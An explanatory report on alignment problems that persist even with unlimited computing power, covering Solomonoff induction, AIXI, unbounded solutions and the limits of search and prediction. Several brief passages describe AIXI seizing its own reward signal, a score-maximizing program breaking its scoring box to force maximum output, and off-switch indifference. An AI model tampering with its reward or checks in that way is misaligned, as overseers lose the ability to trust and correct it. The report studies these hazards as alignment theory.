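# Alignment problems that remain unsolved even with unlimited computing power

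## What unlimited computing power means, and the ideal agents it allows

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals that people intend. Some of its problems are partly problems of computation, because a machine has too little time to examine every possible plan or work out all the consequences of one. Other problems seem to have little to do with the machine's size or speed. A faster computer does not help a programmer who cannot say what a good outcome would be. Theorists have tried to separate the two kinds of problem by assuming unlimited computing power and seeing what is still hard. Much of that work came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It relies on two mathematical ideals, Solomonoff induction and AIXI, which describe how a machine with unlimited computing power would predict and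 act.

The word "alignment" has more than one meaning. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda for MIRI, Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein (2014) called a smarter-than-human system aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". They saw three challenges in building one: making an agent that reliably pursues the goals its designers give it, specifying beneficial goals formally, and ensuring that the agent cooperates while its programmers improve the design, since early designs will contain mistakes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives a common current definition: an AI is aligned when its goals, values and behaviours match what its creators or operators intend. It adds that, in practice, research today deals only with behaviour, because scientists largely do not know what coherent goals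 current systems have, if any. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes a looser usage, in which some people call an AI aligned when it reliably carries out its users' tasks, so aligning it means making it better at those tasks.

Work on unlimited computing power uses the term in roughly Soares and Fallenstein's sense. The agents it studies have explicit goals, which a programmer writes down or a signal conveys, so one can ask both whether the goals are good and whether the agents pursue them.

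### Very large computers and infinite ones

"Unlimited" computing power usually means a finite amount, though far more than physics allows. Eliezer Yudkowsky writes in *Unphysically large finite computer* that, with some cleverness, people might get a googol (10<sup>100</sup>) computations out of the universe. To get 10 to the power of a googol, they would have to get around proton decay and the second law of thermodynamics. Hibbard writes in *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* that, under current physics, the universe can hold no more than about 10<sup>120</sup> bits of information. A computer beyond these limits is imaginary, but it runs ordinary programs, such as those written in Python, and any program that would finish after a finite number of steps does finish.

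Arbital's *Hypercomputer*, an entry in an online reference work on mathematics and alignment, defines a hypercomputer as an imaginary device that can answer questions no finite computer can, however large. The usual example is the halting problem, which asks of any given program whether it will eventually stop or run forever. A huge finite computer can run the program for a googol steps, but if the program is still running after that, it might stop at the next step or never. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single program gives the right answer in every case. A hypercomputer would contain a "halting oracle", a component that returns the answer. Determining whether programs on such a machine halt would require a stronger oracle.

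The difference between finite and infinite machines matters for theory, although nobody will ever run anything on either and Yudkowsky grants that the two are equivalent for practical purposes. He points out that infinite cases have their own mathematical pitfalls, and that theorists sometimes learn something by reducing a problem to a finite computer, even a vast one. This report therefore uses "unlimited computing power" to mean the finite machine and treats infinite computation as a further assumption.

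An unbounded solution to a problem is a fully written program that would solve it on a machine with unlimited computing power. Chess is the standard example. Claude Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, described a program that lists every legal move in a position, then every reply, and so on until each line of play ends in a win, a loss or a draw. Every line ends because the rules declare a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. The program then works backward from the endings to find which positions a player can force to a win. Shannon estimated that there are 10<sup>120</sup> lines from the opening position, so a machine checking one every microsecond would need more than 10<sup>90</sup> years to choose its first move. The program describes the problem completely but is useless in practice. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov,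 47 years later, it relied on ideas that Shannon's ideal program does not need. Shannon chose chess partly because it is "sharply defined" both in its moves and in its ultimate goal, checkmate, so the programmer can take the goal directly from the rules.

Few tasks have goals as explicit as those of chess. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Marcus Hutter (2003) observed that unlimited computation makes perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car or surviving in nature, because defining those tasks well is already a challenge.

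### A sketch of an agent in three steps

To see where the definition is missing, it helps to take an agent apart. In *MIRI's Approach* (2015), Soares gave what he called a "wildly simplified" sketch of what a program has to do in order to act productively in a complex environment:

1. Model the world: take in observations and use them to refine an internal representation of the surroundings.
2. Predict the world: work out what would happen if the system carried out various plans.
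3. Rank outcomes: rate the predicted futures by how good they are, and carry out a plan that leads to a highly rated one.

Soares added that real systems do not separate the steps so neatly. A well-designed program does not predict in detail anything that will obviously rank badly, and it refines the parts of its model that are likely to be needed. Much of this mixing of steps saves computation, so the sketch probably fits an agent with unlimited computing power better than a practical one.

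The internal representation in the modelling step is the agent's world model. It might be a map, a set of equations or a program that simulates the surroundings, as long as the agent can use it to predict the results of actions.

Observations alone do not determine which hypothesis is right. Ten sunrises in a row fit the hypothesis that the sun rises every day just as well as the hypothesis that it rises ten times and then stops. An agent therefore needs a prior, which is the set of probabilities it assigns to hypotheses before it has any data. As observations come in, it raises the probability of hypotheses that predicted them and lowers the rest. A bigger computer can update more hypotheses, but the designer still has to choose the prior.

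The ranking step needs a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. A utility function for a hospital robot might count the patients who recover. Reward is also a number, but the agent receives it as an input signal, as a thermostat receives a temperature reading. In Soares's example, a supervisor presses a reward button whenever the learner does something that looks useful for making diamonds. The presses stand in for what the supervisor wants, but they don't measure how much diamond there is in the world, and the button can be pressed even when the diamonds are fake.

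The literature does not always distinguish utility from reward. Hutter, for example, defines an agent's utility as the sum of its future rewards. This is harmless as long as readers remember that the sum is over signals.

### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, is an ideal method for the modelling and predicting steps. The agent receives a stream of bits, one at a time, and predicts the next one. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that could produce such a stream. The prior favours short programs, halving a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Whenever a new bit arrives, the method discards every program that predicted it incorrectly, then combines the remaining programs' predictions of the next bit according to their weights.

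Suppose the stream so far is 0101010101. A very short program prints "01" over and over. Another prints the same ten digits and then only zeros. Both fit the data, but the second is longer because it needs an instruction to switch to zeros after ten digits, so it gets less weight. Soares and Fallenstein justify this weighting on the grounds that, in reality, the simplest hypothesis that predicts the data is generally correct. If a computable process is producing the stream, the predictions quickly converge on the right ones.

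No finite computer can carry out the method exactly. Some of the candidate programs run forever without printing another bit, and identifying all of them would require solving the halting problem. But Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, explain that Solomonoff's predictions are "limit computable", which means that an ordinary program can keep producing estimates that eventually settle on the correct value. Its user can stop it at any time and take the latest estimate, but can't find out whether it has run for long enough.

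AIXI is Hutter's extension of this method to an agent that acts. In each turn the agent outputs an action and receives an observation and a reward. Its hypotheses are programs that take in actions and return observations and rewards, again with more weight on the shorter ones. To choose an action, AIXI considers everything it could do next, everything it might then observe, everything it could do after that, and so on up to some horizon. This is much like Shannon's tree of moves, except that AIXI takes a weighted average over what the environment might do instead of assuming an opponent's best reply. It adds up the expected reward along the branches, takes the first action of the best plan, and repeats the calculation in the next turn.

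According to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-authored, AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with Solomonoff's weights. It does not collect the most reward in every environment. AIXI also needs no separate instruction to explore, because its calculation already favours an unfamiliar action if that action is likely to yield information that leads to more reward later.

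In terms of Soares's sketch, AIXI's world model is the weighted collection of programs, and AIXI predicts by running them. Its ranking step is almost trivial, because each program outputs a reward and AIXI only has to add up the rewards. It never needs to examine a program to find out what the reward is for.

AIXI is even further from being computable than Solomonoff induction. Leike and Hutter proved that the exact agent is not limit computable, partly because two actions may have exactly the same value and it is hard to establish that they are tied. The agent becomes limit computable if it accepts any action within a small margin of the best and calculates values by a somewhat different formula. Hutter had earlier constructed AIXItl, a variant that limits the length and running time of the programs it considers. Like Shannon's chess program, AIXItl could run on a finite but extremely large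 computer, whereas AIXI itself would need a hypercomputer.

### Assumptions that often come along with unlimited computing power

Researchers who speak of an "unbounded agent" sometimes assume more than unlimited computing power. Yudkowsky's essay *Unbounded analysis* lists four other idealizations that the term can include. The agent may know its environment perfectly, and it may be able to simulate the environment in full. Time may be turn-based, so that the world does not change while the agent thinks. A perfect barrier may also separate the agent from the world, letting only sensory information and motor commands through. Yudkowsky calls these four idealizations "unrealism" to distinguish them from the assumption about computing power.

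AIXI starts out ignorant of its environment and has to learn about it. But the world waits while AIXI computes, and the barrier between them is complete. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons and has no reason to think that the game is simulating the player. Such an agent is usually called "Cartesian", after Descartes's separation of mind and matter. Human brains and robots' processors, however, are part of the world. Arbital's *Cartesian agent* gives the example of someone dropping an anvil on their own head, which destroys the brain that would have received the pain signal. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out that an agent that is part of the world can only use models small enough to fit inside the world they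 describe, and has to reason about itself as a thing made of parts that can change.

The barrier and the computing power are connected in one respect. AIXI's hypotheses cover only computable environments, and AIXI is not computable, so it cannot represent a world that contains itself. It also cannot represent a world that contains a second AIXI, so *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans et al., 2025) widens the class of environments. Researchers at MIRI had already built a version, reflective AIXI, in which the agent and its possible environments have access to the same special oracle. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach, and the one serious limitation they name is that it still assumes unbounded computation. Because reflective AIXI weakens the barrier without limiting the computing power, it is useful evidence that the two assumptions are separable. Anyone who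 claims that a problem survives unlimited computing power should state whether the agent is also behind a barrier.

### What computing power does not supply

Unlimited computing power cannot make up for missing data. A computer of any size that has no record of a patient's blood test cannot report the result. Until it receives the result, it can only give the probabilities that its prior and its other information support. Genewein and colleagues list ignorance and imprecise measurement among the limits on any superintelligence, separately from the physical limits on the speed of computation. Solomonoff induction has the same limitation, since it can discard a wrong program only after receiving a bit that the program failed to predict.

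An agent with unlimited computing power also still needs information about what people want. Hutter started from the premise that, outside special cases, designers know neither the environment an agent will operate in nor the utility function it should have. AIXI handles the unknown environment by learning, and the unknown utility function by assuming that a reward arrives in every turn. Hutter says that this reward will eventually come from people, who will be the environment the agent communicates with, and that "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". AIXI can learn to predict what its supervisors will reward, but the supervisors, or a device they have built, still have to decide which outcomes deserve a high reward.

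## The test: does the problem remain when computing power is unlimited?

A problem comes from a shortage of computing power if someone can write an unbounded solution to it, meaning a program that would solve it given unlimited computing power. The remaining work is then to find a program that does the same job, or nearly does it, on a real machine. If nobody can write an unbounded solution, more computing power will not help, because nobody knows what program to run.

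The answer can change as people learn more. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe published an essay on the Mechanical Turk, a supposed automaton that played chess. Poe argued correctly that a person was hiding inside, but partly on the grounds that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that gears can carry out the steps of Charles Babbage's calculating machine because each step follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no chess move follows necessarily from the position on the board. Poe did not have the idea of a tree of moves, so he could not have described a chess program for a computer of any size. Shannon was able to describe one in 1950, and Yudkowsky suggests in *Unbounded analysis* that he had an easier time mainly because Alonzo Church, Turing and others had by then worked out what computation is.

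### Four versions of the test

In their 2014 agenda, Soares and Fallenstein asked for a formal understanding of an AI system, rather than putting the test in terms of computing power. By this they meant that its designers know precisely what problem it should solve and why it will solve it. Nobody can explain why a system works before it exists, but researchers can already try to define the problem. For chess, the definition includes a rule for recognizing checkmate and the idea of searching a tree of moves. A programmer who had never thought of the tree would have little reason to trust any practical shortcut. The agenda is also broader than the test, since it includes the problem of how to reason well without enough time to work out everything that follows from what one knows. That is a problem largely because computing power is limited.

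Soares stated the test openly the following year, in *MIRI's Approach*. MIRI looked for problems that researchers would "still be unable to solve, even if the challenge were far simpler", for instance with a great deal of computing power and a very simple goal. It then kept the problems that researchers could already study mathematically, that ordinary AI research was unlikely to address, and that nobody could safely hand over to a machine.

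Soares's main example is a computer the size of Jupiter, with access to the internet and to robotic factories and laboratories. Its goal is to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. The programmers don't care how the machine makes the diamond or what it takes apart to get the carbon. Soares wrote that nobody knew how to program even this machine.

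Computer vision was different. If an indestructible box showed pictures, asked questions about them and scored the answers, a bounded version of AIXI would become very good at answering. It would do equally well with a box that asked questions about conversations. Soares added that language processing was nowhere near solved in practice in 2015. Its rapid progress since then fits the idea that the field had already defined the task but lacked an efficient method.

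Yudkowsky considers the full goal rather than a simple one. He says we don't know how to write a Python program that would be "a nice AI" even on a computer larger than physics allows. He recommends separating out parts of that problem and looking for a solution to each that assumes unlimited computing power.

John Wentworth's *Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment* (2020) assumes unlimited data as well as unlimited computing power. Wentworth presents the post as a plain explanation of a standard argument, and the researcher Abram Demski names Yudkowsky's essay as the usual reference in a comment on it. Wentworth uses the example of planning a drive from New York to Los Angeles. The driver plans around the roads and ignores gas stations because they are everywhere, but with an electric car, the charging stations would shape the whole route. Computing power and data are both growing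 quickly, so Wentworth treats them as plentiful, like gas stations. With enough of both, he argues, people basically know how to get the best possible predictions, so predictive power is plentiful too. He therefore asks what would still go wrong if an AI system modelled the world by something like Solomonoff induction. He sees a similar situation in data science, where clients rarely bring both a problem that needs only prediction and the right data to solve it.

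Which problems remain depends on the machine's data, its goal and any barrier around the agent. Unlimited data would supply a patient's missing blood test, which unlimited computing power alone cannot. Soares's simple goal removes the problem of stating what people value, because nobody needs ethics to define diamond. Any difficulty left in the diamond example applies to directing a machine at any goal in the world, good or bad. Soares mentions another possible simplification, which is to assume reliable predictions of human behaviour and ask whether they would be enough to build an aligned AI.

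### The argument behind the test

The case for the test has three steps:

1. Extra computing power cannot make a problem harder, because a program can leave it unused.
2. If nobody knows how to solve a problem with unlimited computing power, then nobody knows how to solve it in practice.
3. When nobody can solve a problem even with unlimited computing power, people do not yet understand the problem.

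The reasoning about unused power is an example of relaxation, removing a constraint from a problem to see what is still hard. For a given problem, let S(B) be the set of programs that solve it in at most B steps. Every program in S(B) is also in S(B′) for any larger B′, so if S(B′) is empty, S(B) is empty too. Wentworth concludes that if the relaxed problem ever seems harder than the original, someone has made a mistake.

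Jacob Cannell, commenting on Soares's essay, suggested that a lot of computing power might make alignment harder. A powerful machine would extend its world model far into the future, where the possibilities branch enormously, and defining a utility function over all of them might be almost impossible. Cannell preferred to start with a small model and extend the model and its values together, as children seem to do. Soares replied that "you can always just… not use it". Logically, this answers the objection, because if Cannell's method works on a small computer, it also works on a huge one that is idle most of the time.

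The reply assumes that only the person solving the problem gets the extra power. A cipher that protects a message from ordinary computers may be useless against an eavesdropper with an unlimited one, so keeping a secret can become harder when everyone's computing power grows. Yudkowsky includes this condition when he describes what AIXI achieves, giving unlimited computing power to the agent but not to its environment. Another commenter on Soares's essay pointed out that two agents with unbounded resources cannot fully reason about each other. For problems that involve several powerful agents, the theorist therefore has to specify which agents have unlimited computing power.

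If nobody knows how to solve a problem with unlimited computing power, nobody knows how to solve it in practice either, because a practical solution is a program that would also run on the larger machine. A learning program together with its training data counts as a solution, so a programmer need not write every rule by hand. Soares and Fallenstein observe that writing a rule to identify cats in images is implausibly difficult, while specifying a system that learns to identify them is possible. It follows only that nobody *knows* a practical solution. People could still build a system that happens to be aligned without anyone being able to say why, but for Soares and Fallenstein, a system that merely seems to work is not enough when a mistake could be catastrophic.

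The claim about understanding is the weakest of the three. Poe's case supports it, because Poe lacked a concept. But people may also lack an unbounded solution because the necessary data is missing, as with the blood test, or because the task is impossible for reasons mathematicians understand well, as with the halting problem. When a problem remains even with unlimited computing power, researchers still have to find out whether it needs a new idea, more information or a more modest goal.

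A related dispute concerns heuristics, the rough methods that real systems use in place of ideal ones. One of the reviewers whom the grant-maker Open Philanthropy asked to assess three MIRI papers doubted that a logical obstacle in the papers mattered, because real agents would reason heuristically and not by proving theorems. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, answered that if heuristics approximate something that would not work, the approximation probably won't work too well either. But Soares also agreed with another reviewer that principled reasoning with probabilities would likely avoid the obstacle, and noted that people more or less manage to trust themselves most of the time. The failure of one ideal method is a reason to worry about its approximations, but a practical system may be approximating something else.

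### Failures that appear only in the limit

In another comment on Wentworth's post, John Maxwell raised a similar difficulty about failures that do not occur with existing algorithms but that theorists expect as data and computing power grow without limit. His example was the "malign universal prior", the worry that some programs in Solomonoff induction contain agents that would skew its predictions. It is unclear how much this matters, since nobody expects to use Solomonoff induction. Maxwell thought the key issue was whether such a problem is "an inevitable result of scaling any algorithm" or a quirk of the particular algorithm.

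Wentworth agreed that the post had not stressed this enough. Assuming unlimited computing power allows a designer to use Solomonoff induction but does not require it. If a designer can avoid a problem just by using another method, the problem is easy, and equally easy on a realistic computer. A problem becomes what Wentworth calls "a good hard-problem candidate" only when nobody knows how to solve it even with every method allowed.

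This reply is right, but it weakens the post's advice. Wentworth had recommended imagining an AI that models the world by Solomonoff induction and expecting the failures that remain to be the hard ones. After the exchange with Maxwell, a researcher who finds such a failure also has to look for other programs that avoid it. AIXI's faults, for example, are evidence about alignment in general only if nobody can describe another design with unlimited computing power that avoids them.

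Donald Hobson, also replying to Wentworth, gave a different reason for assuming infinite computation. Hobson mainly wanted to find parts of a problem that researchers can solve without first solving the rest, and was less interested in finding the hard parts. Most good finite algorithms should approach some neat ideal as computing power grows, and the ideal is often easier to find. For example, brute-force search is simpler than training a neural network by gradient descent, which also requires a method for working out how to adjust each connection. Once researchers have the ideal, they can look for approximations to it.

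Yudkowsky described a similar order of work in an email that Soares published with his own comments. People start by joking that an AI should have an off switch but that whoever holds it might be in danger. Then they realize that making an AI indifferent to the switch is an open technical problem. They next look for a solution that assumes unlimited computing power, and only "much later" for one that works with real machine-learning techniques.

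Hobson's approach can mislead researchers when the practical algorithm does not resemble the ideal one. Cannell's example was simulating an infinite universe. Someone who assumes abundant computing power might try to simulate as much of it as possible, whereas a good program, like some video games, does the same amount of work however large the world is. This does not affect the logic of relaxation, which concerns whether a solution exists, not how researchers find it.

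### What counts as an unbounded solution

A program can look complete when its most important part is missing. In *Unbounded analysis*, Yudkowsky imagines a programmer who believes that a chess program should evaluate the ideal goodness of each move. The programmer writes the code that reads the moves and draws the board, using random numbers as placeholders for goodness, but then cannot write the module that calculates it. "Goodness" was only a name for something the programmer did not understand, and a Greek letter in a formula would have hidden this just as well. An effective specification has no such undefined symbols. Yudkowsky calls the check "Can I write code yet?" and thinks that, with practice, people can apply it at a whiteboard without writing the rest of the program.

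Soares and Fallenstein apply the same standard to a common recipe for intelligence, which is to write down some preferences as a utility function and then work out how much expected utility an agent would produce. This leaves open which possible worlds to consider, how probable each is, and how to score the agent from a model of a world. Solomonoff induction settles all three for an observer outside the world, whose score depends on how well it predicts its next observation. Soares and Fallenstein had no comparable definition for an agent that is part of the world it observes.

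Theorists can also hide a difficulty in what Yudkowsky calls a residual term. AIXI is fully specified only behind its perfect barrier. Without the barrier, the agent can harm itself, and a theorist might say that it now maximizes its expected reward plus an extra term for the value of everything that could alter or destroy its hardware. Unless the theorist explains how to calculate this term, they have only named the problem, and nobody can write the program.

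Other proposals assume the difficulty away. For example, to explain how an agent could trust a successor it has designed, one could assume that the agent simulates the successor exactly, sees everything it would do, and approves it if the results are good. That is a complete program, but it requires the agent to be larger than its successor, and the aim was to understand how agents could build successors at least as capable as themselves. Yudkowsky treats a paper that was too easy to write as a warning sign. He recommends stating exactly what the assumption removed and adding it as a new requirement, which here is that the agent must be able to approve a successor without knowing in advance everything it will do.

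Soares's example also depends on an assumption, though he makes it explicitly, that the box is indestructible. If the box could be broken, a program searching for the highest score would very likely find a plan to open it and make it always output the maximum. Given unlimited computing power, Bounded AIXI therefore solves the problem of scoring well with an indestructible box, but not with an ordinary one.

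A solution that assumes unlimited computing power can be approximate. Cannell took Soares to be asking for perfect answers in a field where everything is approximate. Soares said he was not, and that he would readily accept an answer that relied heavily on statistical modelling, as long as it explained how the method worked in principle.

These standards let people check a proposal for faults. Because Hutter had specified AIXI completely, critics could point out that it would try to seize control of its own reward signal, and nobody could reply that they had meant something else. But nobody can run the proposed program, so some mistakes that a test run would expose are more likely to go unnoticed.

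### Existence and selection

One can show that a solution exists without being able to say what it is. In *A nonconstructive existence proof of aligned superintelligence*, the blogger Roko argues this way against the claim that aligned superintelligence is impossible even in principle. The argument relies on everything being finite. Physics limits how much information a region of space can hold, and people could describe any outcome they can bring about in a finite list of instructions. A machine's behaviour can also be written as a finite table that gives an output for every input. If a group of people could achieve some good outcome, one of the possible tables produces the actions that achieve it.

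There are many such tables even for very simple machines. A machine that receives a 20-bit message and answers yes or no has 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, possible inputs. There are 2<sup>1,048,576</sup> ways to fill in its answers, a number with more than 315,000 digits. A finite computer with unlimited power could list them all, though no physical computer could.

One commenter objected that a table with good results is not necessarily a superintelligence. Roko answered that achieving the best possible outcome should be enough. Another said people want a process that stays safe indefinitely, not a single end state, and Roko thought the argument would also work for processes. Roko also admitted not knowing what would follow if infinite computation were possible. The argument is fairly convincing on its own terms if at least one outcome within human reach is good enough to count as aligned.

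Shannon's chess program can use the rules of chess to tell which lines of play end in a win. A program for alignment could list every table, but that alone would not be an unbounded solution, because the program would also need a way to tell good tables from bad ones. Even if it could try each table in a perfect simulation, someone would still have to specify which simulated futures are good.

A commenter on Roko's post proposed a way to choose. An extremely capable AI would predict how desirable a representative sample of people would find each possible state of the world. It would give less weight to people who were drunk or ill, allow for those who would later change their minds, and average the results. It would then lower each score to account for its own uncertainty and select the state with the highest score. As summarized in the comment, the method requires "some chosen (and preferably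 fair) averaging algorithm", which a programmer would have to supply before the program could run.

The reply to this proposal was that searching for the highest score is itself dangerous. A parent who ranks 20 local childminders by quality divided by cost will probably be fine, even if the formula is crude. But using the same formula to search every possible arrangement of matter in a space of eight cubic metres could find something that scores extremely well and is nothing like a childminder. The commenter answered that the penalty for uncertainty should grow with the size of the search. Choosing among 20 candidates takes just over four bits, while choosing among all arrangements of matter takes many times Avogadro's number (about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup>) of bits, so the AI would have to stay much closer to what it knows well. This rule may be sensible, but it is part of the criterion, and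 more computing power does not provide it.

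## What unlimited computing power removes: search, prediction and planning

With unlimited computing power, a machine could search through every candidate solution to a problem, predict any process that follows computable rules, and choose the plan with the highest predicted reward. Mathematicians have proved results about each of these abilities, but the proofs rest on assumptions that more computing power does not make true.

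### Search

Exhaustive search goes through a list of every candidate in a fixed order and stops at the first that passes a test. A program can open a safe with a six-digit code by trying all 1,000,000 codes. It can look for a proof by running a proof checker on every string of symbols up to some length. If the list is finite and every test finishes, the search finishes too, and it finds a solution if the list contains one.

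The drawback is the number of candidates. A design that takes 1,000 bits to write down is one of 2<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 10<sup>301</sup>, possible designs. Genewein and colleagues list the results of complexity theory, which concern how many steps a problem requires, among the limits on any superintelligence. They add that these are often worst-case limits and that approximate methods often do much better. Unlimited computing power removes this kind of limit for any finite problem.

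Unlimited computing power does not provide the test that a search needs to recognize a solution. A computer can check proofs, as it did for many of those in the hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI's AI produced in 2026. Babysitting a nephew, which Leike and Hutter list among the problems that still seem difficult with infinite computation, has no such checker. A program could list every way of spending an afternoon with the nephew, but someone would have to write the function that identifies a good afternoon, and the program would have to predict how the nephew would react.

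### Prediction

Solomonoff induction deals with the second difficulty, learning how the world will react. According to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, Solomonoff published a first estimate of the method's errors 14 years after the theory itself, and this estimate is the key result that justifies using the method on long sequences of low complexity.

Suppose a process produces bits one at a time, with some true probability that the next bit is 0. The process may be random, but a program must be able to calculate its probabilities. Call the process μ, and let K(μ) be its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that does this. At each step, take the difference between the true probability of a 0 and the probability that Solomonoff's method gives, and square it. Let S<sub>n</sub> be the expected value of this squared error at the nth bit, averaged over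 everything the process might have produced so far. The theorem, as *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives it, is:

S<sub>1</sub> + S<sub>2</sub> + S<sub>3</sub> + … ≤ K(μ) × (ln 2) / 2

If the true process takes 1,000 bits to describe, the right-hand side is 1,000 × 0.693 / 2, or about 347. The total never exceeds this, however long the sequence. Over the first million bits, the average squared error is therefore at most 0.00035, so the typical gap between the predicted and the true probability is less than two percentage points.

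The bound is uninformative for the first few hundred bits, because a squared error cannot exceed 1, so the errors from 300 predictions could not add up to 347 anyway. It also doesn't restrict when the errors occur. A 1,000-bit process might include a rule that takes effect only after the billionth bit, and the method might then predict badly for a while.

The bound is easiest to explain when the process is not random. Suppose a 1,000-bit program produces the whole sequence. The method gives this program a starting weight of 2<sup>−1,000</sup>, and the program never makes a wrong prediction, so the probability that the method assigns to the whole sequence cannot fall below 2<sup>−1,000</sup>. That probability is the product of the probabilities the method gave to each bit in turn. Each time it gave the correct bit a probability of one half or less, the product shrank by at least half, and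 this can happen at most 1,000 times.

When the process is random, even a predictor that knows the true probabilities makes mistakes. Leike and Hutter report that if that predictor makes E errors, Solomonoff induction makes at most E plus a number on the order of √E. The extra errors become a negligible share of the total as E grows.

All of this assumes that the true process is one of the hypotheses. Solomonoff's list contains every computable process, and Genewein and colleagues describe it as a widely accepted conjecture that a computer could simulate any physical process that uses finite resources. However, the physicist Roger Penrose has proposed that consciousness may involve physics that no computer could simulate. No finite computer can run the method exactly, but *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a similar bound for any countable list of hypotheses that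 includes the true one. The bound depends on the true hypothesis's prior probability. A very large finite computer could therefore use every program up to some length that produces each bit within some time, and the guarantee would still hold if the true process was on this shorter list.

A program's length also depends on the programming language. Translating between two languages adds a fixed number of bits, which changes the bound only modestly. If the translator takes 100 bits, the bound in the example rises from 347 to 381.

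### Planning

AIXI adds actions and rewards. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, wrote its simplest version in one line:

a<sub>k</sub> := arg max<sub>a<sub>k</sub></sub> Σ<sub>o<sub>k</sub>r<sub>k</sub></sub> … max<sub>a<sub>m</sub></sub> Σ<sub>o<sub>m</sub>r<sub>m</sub></sub> [r<sub>k</sub> + … + r<sub>m</sub>] Σ<sub>q : U(q, a<sub>1</sub>…a<sub>m</sub>) = o<sub>1</sub>r<sub>1</sub>…o<sub>m</sub>r<sub>m</sub></sub> 2<sup>−ℓ(q)</sup>

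Here a, o and r are an action, an observation and a reward. The current turn is k and the last turn of the agent's life is m. The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

- 2<sup>−ℓ(q)</sup> is the weight of a program q that is ℓ(q) bits long. Each program is a hypothesis about the environment.
- The sum over q adds up the weights of all programs that, given the actions a<sub>1</sub> to a<sub>m</sub>, would output exactly the observations and rewards o<sub>1</sub>r<sub>1</sub> to o<sub>m</sub>r<sub>m</sub>. U is the universal machine that runs them. The early part of this sequence has already happened, so any program that got it wrong drops out.
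- [r<sub>k</sub> + … + r<sub>m</sub>] is the total reward from now until the end.
- Each Σ over an observation and a reward averages over what the environment might do in that turn, and each max picks the best action for that turn. They alternate because the agent can wait to see the result of one action before choosing the next.
- The first arg max returns the action to take now.

Suppose that AIXI has one turn left and only two programs fit the past. The first is 10 bits long and gives a reward of 1 for pressing the left button and 0 for the right. The second is 12 bits long and gives a reward of 10 for the right button and 0 for the left. The shorter program has four times the weight, so their probabilities are 80% and 20%. The expected reward is 0.8 for the left button and 2 for the right, so AIXI presses the right button even though it assigns the first program a higher probability.

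With two possible actions and two possible responses per turn, 100 turns give 4<sup>100</sup> branches, or about 10<sup>60</sup>. Unlimited computing power makes it possible to search them all. But the designer still has to choose the lifetime m or a rule for discounting later rewards. Genewein and colleagues note that no single way of trading early rewards against late ones is optimal for tasks without a fixed end.

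AIXI's main optimality property is that it achieves the highest expected reward under its own weights. This follows almost directly from its formula, which selects actions to maximize that reward. Much of what people hope for from such an agent is conjecture. Hutter expected AIXI to be highly creative, for example, but said that nobody had yet formalized or proved this. An approximation called MC-AIXI-CTW provides some practical evidence for the design. It learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

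### Alignment difficulties that shrink

Better search, prediction and planning would help with several alignment problems, including side effects. People often approve a harmful plan because they cannot work out all its consequences. A machine with an accurate world model and unlimited computing power could work them out as far as its information allowed, but it would not necessarily avoid the harms it foresaw. AIXI, for example, chooses actions by their expected total reward, so a harm that it predicts perfectly affects its choice only if the harm changes the reward.

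Testing a plan in simulation would also become more reliable. Soares and Fallenstein describe a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm, which improves designs by repeated variation and selection, to build an oscillator. The algorithm turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified oscillating signals from nearby computers. A test on a virtual board with only the features that seemed relevant would not have revealed this danger, because the algorithm could not have found the solution there. With unlimited computing power, the designers could simulate the electromagnetic fields in the whole room instead of guessing which features mattered, but they would still need to know the physics and what was in the room. Genewein and colleagues point out that people have to run some experiments in real time because they cannot simulate organisms,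 economies or the weather precisely enough. More computing power would remove part of this obstacle, but not the part caused by imprecise measurements.

Safer methods may need more computation. A developer might want to check every plan in simulation, or have several independent models assess it and act only when they agree, but a competitor who skips these steps gets a faster system. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* presents an agent called BoMAI whose algorithm is well defined but intractable, in the hope that designers can later carry its safety features over to practical systems. With unlimited computing power, the intractability would not matter. But a system that waits for a person's approval would still lose time, and one that may not take certain actions would still lose whatever those actions would have achieved.

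### Priors that the data never corrects

Solomonoff's bound applies to a predictor that receives the data whatever it does. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. Suppose an agent opens the same door every day for a moderate reward. The door next to it might lead to a much larger reward, or to no reward ever again. After a million days at the first door, the agent's odds between these two hypotheses are the same as at the start.

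*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how badly AIXI can be affected by the choice of prior. To build what the paper calls a dogmatic prior, a theorist picks any computable policy (a rule for choosing actions), such as always doing nothing, and invents an environment that behaves like AIXI's usual mixture of hypotheses as long as the agent follows that policy. Once the agent deviates, the environment gives zero reward forever, which the paper calls hell.

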